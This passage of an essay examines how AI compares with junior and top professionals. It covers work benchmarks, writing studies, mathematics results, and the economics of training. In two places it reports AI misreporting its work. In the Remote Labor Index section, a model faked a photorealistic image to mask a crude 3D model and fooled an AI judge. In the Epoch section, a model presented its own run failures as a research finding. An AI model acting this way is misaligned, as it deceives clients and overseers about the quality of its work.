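| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can perform at one level on a single task and at a lower level across tasks in general. The chess program Stockfish is Superhuman at chess and can't do anything else.

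The scale at least has a stated comparison group, "skilled adults", but that group is broad. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues mean adults who are literate and fluent in the language, most of whom have never been paid for their writing. Suppose that one fluent adult in 200 writes for a living, and that these are also the best writers. A system at the 99th percentile of fluent adults would be a Virtuoso on this scale but would write worse than every professional. In reality, many good writers do something else for a living, but a system rated "Expert" on this scale still need not be as good as a typical worker in the field.

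The imaginary exam system's rating also depends on which people count as the skilled adults. It is Competent if they are the applicants, and only Emerging if they are the practitioners.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Exams are a poor stand-in for work, so some researchers now build tests from work people have been paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and retail management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a written request and a finished result. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's work with an AI system's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

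Of the first models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. OpenAI has since reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

These human opponents were probably better than typical workers. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years' experience and a record of promotion or professional recognition, and the workers' former employers included Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. They were not necessarily top professionals, though, because large firms also employ many people near the middle of their field.

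In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects instead of office tasks. Most of the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether it was at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

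Manus, initially the best agent, met that standard in six of 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Those six were worth $1,720 in total, out of $143,991 for all 240, so they were cheaper than average, but six is too few to show that AI takes cheap work first.

Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best rate of 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so today's rate is probably higher. Part of the increase may come from the newer agents' better setup, which included more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised successive drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out.

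The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 a project. If every attempt reached the limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Actual spending was probably lower, because the evaluators set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. But the client would also have to find the one acceptable result among six attempts.

### Why the results are so far apart

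The clearest comparison is for GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39.0 per cent on GDPval and completed 1.7 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The difference in human baselines can't explain this gap, because GPT-5 came far closer to matching people from Goldman Sachs on GDPval than to matching the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index. Those freelancers, whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited, had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned an average of $23,364, or very roughly $10 an hour.

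The kind of work seems to matter much more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which suit language models. Their own projects include a lot of video, architecture and 3D design, which require an agent to use specialist software and then look at or listen to what it has made. Evaluators found that 45.6 per cent of the AI results were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete and 17.6 per cent contained corrupted files. The incomplete results included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

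GDPval also gives the model a complete brief, whereas much of a professional's work is finding out what the brief should be. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. But Upwork clients had also written down what they wanted, so the complete brief probably explains less of the gap than the kind of work does.

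Tests also differ in their standard for success. On GDPval a grader can prefer the better of two flawed reports, but a client can refuse both. A whole project may need several parts to be good enough at once. If a system got each part right 39 per cent of the time, independently, it would finish a four-part project 0.39⁴, or 2.3 per cent, of the time. That is close to GPT-5's actual result, though probably by coincidence. If long projects simply had more parts to get wrong, success should fall as projects get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that it did not. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can write some code in minutes that would take a person hours.

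The Remote Labor Index may also overstate how reliably freelancers deliver acceptable work. The researchers bought samples of work that freelancers had already finished, so the comparison leaves out the missed deadlines and abandoned projects of ordinary freelancing.

Both tests leave out work that depends on dealing with people. GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication, and the Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management. If senior workers are valuable mainly for such work, as some argue, even a perfect score on either test would not show that AI could replace them.

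### Why winning half the time is not equal reliability

An AI system can win half its comparisons with a professional and still be less reliable, because a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose a professional always delivers a usable report. One AI system's reports are slightly better half the time and slightly worse the other half. Another's are brilliant half the time and useless the other half. Both systems have a 50 per cent win rate, but only the first could work without someone reading every page.

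Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5's work in the comparisons it had lost. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including about 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like an incorrect diagnosis. GPT-5 won 39 per cent of comparisons and so lost up to 61 in 100, which means perhaps 18 results in 100 were unfit for use, including two that were catastrophic. The experts did not grade the professionals' losing entries this way, so it is not known how much more often GPT-5 failed badly than the professionals did.

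The graders weren't entirely reliable either. In 23 per cent of the ratings, the new experts preferred GPT-5's work after all. Across the whole test, two experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

Checking and redoing AI's work uses up much of the time it saves. The professionals took 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But an expert took 109 minutes to assess the result. If the expert then redid every task that GPT-5 lost, the process would be only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the same formula and reviewing time, a win rate of 83 per cent would make it about 2.2 times as fast. Neither figure accounts for the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses.

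AI judges can overrate AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. Detecting this requires opening the model in the right software, which AI judges still do badly.

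### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested models on its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas, such as graphic design and planning research. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They count this as failure because the work would still have gone back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A manager who looked only at the share of criteria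 met might think such a report was nearly done, even though its main finding was wrong.

Newer models did not change this result. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

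This is good evidence that leading models can't yet take over whole pieces of work at a demanding employer. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with typical workers, because an employer's standard doesn't show how many workers would meet it. Many competent analysts might also fall short if they had only one attempt and knew no more about the employer than a new hire.

The choice of tasks also affects what a test shows. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing at the remaining tasks even as staff hand over more of their work to it.

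### Contests against the best

In some contests AI has matched or beaten every human entrant. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV (2026), so the AI systems were level with the top 1 per cent.

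These contestants are the stars of their contests, but they aren't top professionals. Olympiad contestants are still at school, and ICPC teams consist of students. The contests also remove much of what professionals do, since somebody else has chosen the problems, stated them completely and made sure that a solution exists. A senior developer may spend weeks working out which problem the client has. (AI has also produced new results in research mathematics, where nobody supplies the answer in advance, and that is better evidence about top professionals.)

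A perfect score also hides how much better one entrant is than another, so the difficulty of a test can matter as much as the choice of opponents. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it won 17 per cent and the best model won 20 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. A test at only the basic difficulty would have left almost no room for a top player to do better. Similarly, an office task that any competent employee can complete can show whether AI matches a typical worker, but not whether it matches the best.

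### Studies of AI writing

Writing has no answer key, so the result depends on who judges as well as on who writes.

*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 100,000 members of the general public on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead still. A computer scored the lists, and writing such lists is not paid work, so the test is very different from professional writing.

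Experts found AI much weaker than published authors at writing stories. *Art or Artifice?* (2024), by Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, compared 12 stories from *The New Yorker* with stories that three AI models wrote from the same plots. Ten creative-writing experts judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and structure. The magazine's stories passed about 85 per cent of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 9 and 30 per cent.

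*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a single leading author, the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 titles and wrote a short piece for each of the 60. Critics and literary scholars clearly preferred Pron's pieces.

Ordinary readers, by contrast, can prefer AI imitations to the work of even more famous writers. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed non-experts poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, alongside imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers could not tell them apart and rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers sometimes mistook the difficulty of a real poem for AI incoherence. Few people would conclude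 that a 2022 chatbot was a better poet than Dickinson, but the readers' preference would be the right measure if they were buying verses for birthday cards.

Experts no longer reliably prefer human writing either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing compete with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers further trained a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62 per cent of the time. Lay judges preferred the AI version in both cases. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), put the median cost of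 training and running the model at $81 per author.

This is the strongest result for AI among these studies, because the judges were experts and the human writers were trained. But the 50 acclaimed authors did not compete. The human writers were copying someone else's style, which they hadn't studied to do, and the passages ran to at most 450 words. An imitation of that length doesn't need an original style or a plot that holds together for 300 pages. The result is more worrying for people who write short pieces to order than for the authors whose books the model learned from.

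The buyer determines whose judgment of the writing matters. An editor at a literary magazine reads somewhat like the experts in these studies, but a shop that needs product descriptions wants text its customers will read without noticing the writing. This may be part of why writers on Upwork were losing orders in 2023, when experts were failing most AI stories.

### Errors in both directions

Testing AI against top professionals can hide the displacement of ordinary workers. If an AI system could outperform 270 of the 300 licensed practitioners in the exam example, the best ten would still beat it every time. A newspaper could accurately report that AI had failed to match the profession's leaders in a year when firms had stopped hiring most of the others. Pron did beat GPT-4, but that result had no bearing on whether a copywriter would get another order.

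Testing against average people makes the opposite mistake likely. A system that outscored 600 of the 1,000 applicants would be better than the average applicant but still worse than every practitioner.

Even the right percentile among practitioners doesn't determine who loses work, because many buyers don't need work of average quality. Suppose the 300 practitioners each do one job per week, and the clients for 120 of those jobs would accept the standard of the weakest practitioner. An AI system at the 17th percentile, if cheap and reliable enough, could take all 120 jobs, or two-fifths of the work, even though five out of six practitioners are better than it. Some of those jobs are now done by excellent practitioners, who take them for the income. If the other 180 clients insist on at least typical quality, the system gets none of their jobs until it reaches the 50th percentile.

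## Whether top professionals come next

Some people who accept that AI is taking junior work expect senior work to follow. They argue that AI keeps improving, so a task that needs a partner today may need only software in a few years. A leading tax lawyer takes decades to train and can advise perhaps a few dozen clients at a time, but a company that builds an equally good AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow. A law firm that has saved money by giving first drafts to AI will also want to try it on the partners' work, which costs far more per hour.

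If they are right, experience only delays the loss of work. The payroll records can't settle this, because they show only what firms have done with the AI available so far.

### Two forecasts

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. In the ADP records, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and AI may not have caused all of that. At the same pace, the fall would reach about 23 per cent by May 2030, when Amodei's five years end. His forecast could still come true, but only if the decline gets much faster.

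*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) makes a forecast about top professionals, whereas Amodei's was about beginners. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thought early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

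The change of mind came largely from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

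The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, which matters more in mathematics than settling individual conjectures. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. A laboratory looking for a better training method needs to know whether a method works, and can find out by running it.

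That is a good reason to expect fast progress in AI research, but it gives weaker support to the further claim about "every field." If a lawyer advises a client to settle, nobody sees how the trial would have gone, and a bad clause in a contract may do no harm for ten years. Faster AI research would not supply this missing feedback, though better AI might learn to manage with less of it.

### Reasons to expect a slower change

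In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI's effects appear. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Much of the work clients pay top professionals for is similarly open-ended, so the result is evidence against their early replacement. However, the test used the agents available at the time, and the three researchers plan to repeat it as models improve.

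Top professionals may still be replaced under their argument. They treat a bottleneck as something to study and perhaps remove, and they cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of rules that protect existing arrangements but harm the public. A single vote to repeal such a ban could end the protection it gives lawyers.

The researcher Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In an earlier interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed not only more horsepower but also new forms of transport, farming, law and finance, and the growth of cities.

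Even the slower forecast date of 2040 falls within many people's careers. Someone who joins a law firm at 25 in 2026 would be 39 by then, while a partner who is 55 in 2026 would be 69 and probably retired.

### Rosen's theory of superstars

Cheap AI of average quality need not reduce demand for the best professionals. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He observed that hearing several mediocre singers one after another does not add up to one outstanding performance. When buyers can't make up for lower quality by buying more, slightly more talented people can earn much more.

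Suppose a company faces a lawsuit over $10 million. A typical lawyer charges $50,000 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning, while a top lawyer has a 70 per cent chance. The extra ten percentage points are worth $1 million on average, so the company should be willing to pay the top lawyer up to $1.05 million. If AI then matches the typical lawyer at almost no cost, the typical lawyer's fee collapses. The company should still be willing to pay the top lawyer up to $1 million, because buying more average defences wouldn't raise its chance of winning to 70 per cent.

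The argument fails when the buyer needs only adequate work or when AI becomes nearly as good as the top professionals. The table shows the most a client should pay the top lawyer instead of using free AI.

| AI's chance of winning | $10 million dispute | $100,000 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 65% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 69% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 70% | $0 | $0 |

If the top lawyer won't take a case for less than $200,000, the client with the small dispute never hires them. The client with the large dispute keeps hiring them until AI's chance of winning passes 68 per cent. Demand for top professionals could therefore hold up for years while AI improves, then disappear after one last small improvement, so steady demand today is weak evidence about later demand. Their fees should fall earlier, because in the example the most a client would pay drops by half well before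 anyone stops hiring the lawyer.

The top lawyer can also use AI. If AI alone wins the large dispute 70 per cent of the time and the lawyer using AI wins 75 per cent, the lawyer is still worth $500,000. That contribution may not stay so large, though.

Rosen's theory is also about scale. A recording lets one singer reach millions of listeners at little extra cost, so the best singers can serve most of the market and the merely good ones lose their audience. AI could similarly extend a top lawyer's reach by doing the routine parts of each case. But a top-quality AI system would fit the theory better than any lawyer, because another copy costs so little. The software would then be the superstar, and the income would go to the company that owns it, or stay with clients if several companies sell equally good systems.

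AI also changes how much variety buyers can choose from. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, cites an experiment in which story ideas from AI raised the least creative writers to the level of the most creative, who did not benefit. The ideas also made the stories more alike. A publisher looking for something distinctive would then have as much reason as before to pay for an unusual writer.

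### What clients want besides good work

A system that matches a top professional's best reports can't replace that person unless it also does the whole job reliably and somebody is willing and legally able to use it in their place. Reputation, responsibility, trust and the choice of problems are all obstacles. These obstacles would last longest if they depended on being a person, since an AI system can't become one however much its abilities improve.

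Reputation mostly comes from ability. A client who can't judge a legal opinion relies on the lawyer's reputation, which is based on years of earlier work. Saunders suggests that when work becomes cheap to produce but stays expensive to check, people may go back to trusting names and records. A large supply of plausible AI opinions could therefore make an established name more valuable for a while. But AI can build a record too. A lawyer who handles 50 cases a year would need a thousand years to match the experience of a system that handles 50,000. The system's record would be less informative if its supplier changed the model every few months, since each new version might fail in new ways.

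Sometimes people are buying the name itself, as with well-known novelists. Such a name protects a novelist from competition from both AI and other human authors, but few professionals have one.

Legal responsibility depends much more on being a person. Clients can sue a lawyer and a regulator can take away the lawyer's licence, whereas an AI system has no money or licence to lose. Yet the responsible person does not have to do the work. *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses a case in which AI supplies both the questions and the answers for a research paper, while the human author reads the paper and takes responsibility for its content.

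A rule that a person must sign AI-written work may save few jobs. If a legal opinion takes ten hours to write and fifteen minutes to read and sign, one lawyer can sign 40 in the time it took to write one. Courts and insurers might insist on a more thorough check, which would save more jobs. Under either rule, the signer need not be among the best in the field. If the law allowed it, a company could also accept liability for its AI system and insure itself.

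To trust an adviser, clients want to know that the adviser is competent, discreet and loyal. They may doubt that an AI company has their interests at heart, though a human adviser who earns more from a long dispute raises the same doubt. Some people also prefer to deal with a person, and universities offer some evidence of this. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that students have long had excellent lectures and texts online, yet teaching in person remains essential to universities. They also mention the inertia of the educational system, so a preference for human teachers is not the whole explanation.

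Choosing which problem to solve, seemingly the most secure part of a senior professional's work, involves both predicting which questions will lead somewhere and deciding what is worth wanting. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually make those predictions better than people. But Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that no machine, however capable, can decide what matters to us. Braverman writes that if somebody invented alchemy and gold lost its value the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. Mathematicians may likewise change what they value once proofs are easy to produce.

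This argument implies that AI won't replace the person whose goals count, but in most professions that person is the client. A company decides whether it wants to merge with a rival, and it hires a consultant to say whether the merger would work. If AI gave better advice, the company would still make the decision, but the consultant would lose the work. Pure mathematicians are unusual because they largely set their own goals. Even they depend on universities and governments, which could decide to stop paying them.

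### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of what happens to people when AI reaches the top of a field, because AI has now solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximate solutions computers can find efficiently. In November Anthropic announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers and related patterns that implies the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Claude and a number theorist at Anthropic completed it in about six weeks. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis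 around 2050.

Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). If rival laboratories can prove the same result within hours of each other, no single company may be able to charge a superstar's fee for long.

In producing these proofs, AI did not do everything that a leading mathematician does. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. A program has checked them all, but DeepTech reports that people had not yet worked out how the argument goes. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She found OpenAI's paper too badly written to read without AI's help. But she also imagined that mathematics would be heavenly for people with creative ideas,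 because AI could help them check those ideas and carry them out.

In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet progress stalls. He offers this as a scenario to avoid rather than a prediction. The scenario makes sense only if progress includes people's understanding, and by that measure AI has not replaced the best mathematicians, though it already competes with them at proving theorems.

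Leading mathematicians have not been dismissed in large numbers. Universities don't pay professors according to how many theorems they prove, and they also need people to teach. Etingof and Gerovitch note that donors endowed some posts specifically for mathematics, and that universities generally can't use that money for anything else. Replacing academic mathematicians would also save little money, since only about 8,000 people do research in the field in the United States, according to Braverman.

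### How young mathematicians reacted

The distress is clearest among people without permanent posts. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. This figure measures how many people became less likely to stay, not how much less likely they became or how many will leave. Someone whose estimated chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as someone who has decided to quit.

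According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 per cent of respondents expected it to become harder to get an academic post. DeepTech reports that more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research. More than half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it, but about 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often because they feared falling behind.

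The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the Riemann proof. The answers also record expectations rather than job losses. One respondent thought it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because more of them would be needed to keep up with it.

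The job market forecast in Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) is less dramatic. It predicts that the strongest students in theoretical computer science, a field close to mathematics, will still find good posts, while the next tier will have more trouble than in the past. Quite a few departments were advertising several positions. The forecast attributes much of the difficulty to strained university finances, visa policy, cuts in research funding and a coming fall in student numbers. Here too, people near the top do better than those below them, but mainly because only the richer universities are still hiring.

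### Hiring when papers say less about ability

A published proof used to be good evidence that its author could do mathematics. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, estimates that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. Recommendation letters have also lost value. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, says that many now seem to come from AI.

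Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and any number of earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, notes that many European committees and funding bodies already judge applicants on a few chosen papers. Etingof and Gerovitch would also give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examination.

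Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would go further and give no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to contributions such as choosing the problem or making the decisive observation. This would reward what people still add, but the standard would rise with every new model. A student could spend two years on an argument and earn no credit for it because AI learned to produce it in the meantime.

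Committees also have to decide whether to reward explanation. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls announcing a theorem on a slide and never writing out the proof. He hoped somebody younger would do it, but the announcement had removed the incentive because the credit was already taken. AI may remove that incentive for thousands of theorems. If committees rewarded people for making such proofs understandable, young mathematicians would have plenty of work, though not necessarily the work they entered the field to do. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, the doctoral student Harlev (2026) asks committees to state in this year's advertisements which activities they will reward.

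### Why juniors may pay even when AI equals the best

AI that proves theorems as well as a leading professor threatens the professor's job less than the student's prospects, because the professor already has a permanent post. Suppose a department employs 30 tenured professors and 10 postdocs on two-year contracts, and has to cut four posts. Dismissing professors is slow and difficult, so the department leaves four postdoc positions empty when the contracts end. Juniors lose 40 per cent of their posts and professors lose none, regardless of what AI can do. One survey respondent feared that an administrator would compare a $40,000 postdoc grant with $2,000 worth of AI use, a comparison nobody makes each year for a tenured professor.

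Established mathematicians also proved their ability when papers were still good evidence of it. The proposed hiring rule counts any number of works from before July 2026, and sensibly treats those older papers as more informative. But a student who began a doctorate in September 2026 has no papers from before the cutoff and has to convince a committee through talks and interviews, which are harder to compare across hundreds of applicants. A candidate five years older can point to papers that no one suspects AI wrote.

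Juniors may therefore lose out first even in a field where AI performs as well as the best professionals. The partners in a law firm, for example, own the firm and are unlikely to start by replacing themselves, so the firm might stop hiring trainees even if AI could also do the partners' work. Partners are less secure than professors, though, because their clients could leave for a new firm that uses two partners and good AI to offer the same work for less.

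## Where senior workers come from if fewer juniors are hired

Over a few decades, a profession's juniors become its seniors. A law firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 still has all its partners, but those partners learned the job as trainees, and somebody will have to replace them when they retire.

In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) call entry-level tasks "the curriculum" of skilled work. Lawyers learn to advise clients by reviewing contracts, and consultants learn judgement by doing the analysis behind other people's recommendations. Junior writers likewise become senior ones by spending a decade on writing that gets little attention, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Some of that practice was probably the low-paid work that freelance writers have been losing.

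The effects of lost training take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that a junior developer who learned less in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. Suppose a profession has 300 seniors. Each year 10 retire, and 10 juniors who have finished eight years of training replace them. If firms cut junior hiring by a fifth in 2026, the profession still has 300 seniors until 2034, then loses two a year. If firms notice the shortage in 2039 and restore hiring, it keeps growing until 2047, when it reaches 26.

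Firms could soften a shortage of senior workers by promoting a larger share of their juniors, since many now leave before they reach senior posts. If AI can do senior work by 2034, the shortage will matter little to employers. The worst case for them is that AI takes over the tasks juniors learn from but never becomes good enough to replace the seniors.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that much of today's productivity gain comes from people who built their judgement before AI existed. If so, a firm that sees its senior workers doing well with AI may overestimate what later generations will achieve with the same tools.

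### Paying for training with cheap work

Juniors usually get their training by working for less than their work is worth, rather than by paying the firm. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model how this exchange changes when AI can do some of the work. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that the novice in their model has no money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later. The firm therefore profits from the novice only while the training lasts, so it stretches the training out.

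AI raises the amount a trainee must know to be useful, because firms don't need trainees for work that AI does almost for free. AI may also make fully trained workers more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and makes the later years of training more valuable to the firm. Garicano and Rayo consider the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end it.

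A simplified version of the exchange shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works for no pay and can leave at any time to earn the full value of what they have learned so far. They stay only if finishing the training is worth at least as much as leaving. If a trained worker produces V a year and everyone discounts future income at a rate r, then a trainee with s years left can know at most enough to produce

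V × e^(−rs)

a year. If the firm taught any faster, the trainee would leave. Over T years of training, the firm's gain in today's money is

T × V × e^(−rT),

which is largest when T = 1/r. The trainee then starts out able to produce V/e, because the firm teaches that much at the beginning. If AI alone produces less than V/e, the firm's plan doesn't change. If AI produces more, the firm has to teach the trainee more before getting any useful work, and has less knowledge left to exchange for labour.

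The table uses a discount rate of 20 per cent a year and leaves out the cost of teaching.

| AI's output alone, per year | Trained worker's output, per year | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $100,000 | 3.3 | 5.0 | $184,000 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | $173,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 | $89,000 |
| $80,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 | $367,000 |

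If teaching a beginner costs $100,000, training is no longer profitable in the third row. It is profitable again in the fourth, where AI has doubled what a trained worker can produce, even though the ratio is still below e. If the ratio is above e, AI hasn't made training less profitable, but training can still be profitable when the ratio is lower.

Kellogg Insight describes a law firm where associates start on more advanced work and finish their training sooner, so the partners profit from them for less time. The table probably understates the danger, because it counts all of a trainee's output once that output exceeds AI's. A firm that could run AI without the trainee would count only the amount by which the trainee's output exceeds AI's.

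### When trained workers can leave

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms spend too little on teaching skills that are useful elsewhere because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano argues that firms used to get around this by earning money from juniors while training them. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which more than covered the associate's salary.

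Suppose a firm trains graduates for two years, and three out of five leave for a rival as soon as they finish. Whichever firm employs a trained worker makes $150,000 from them over the following years, after paying their salary. AI lowers the value of what each graduate produces during training by $50,000.

| Per graduate | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Salary during training | $120,000 | $120,000 |
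| Supervision | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of the graduate's work | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Net cost of training | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Later profit the training firm can expect (two-fifths of $150,000) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Result for the training firm | +$30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Result for the industry as a whole | +$120,000 | +$70,000 |

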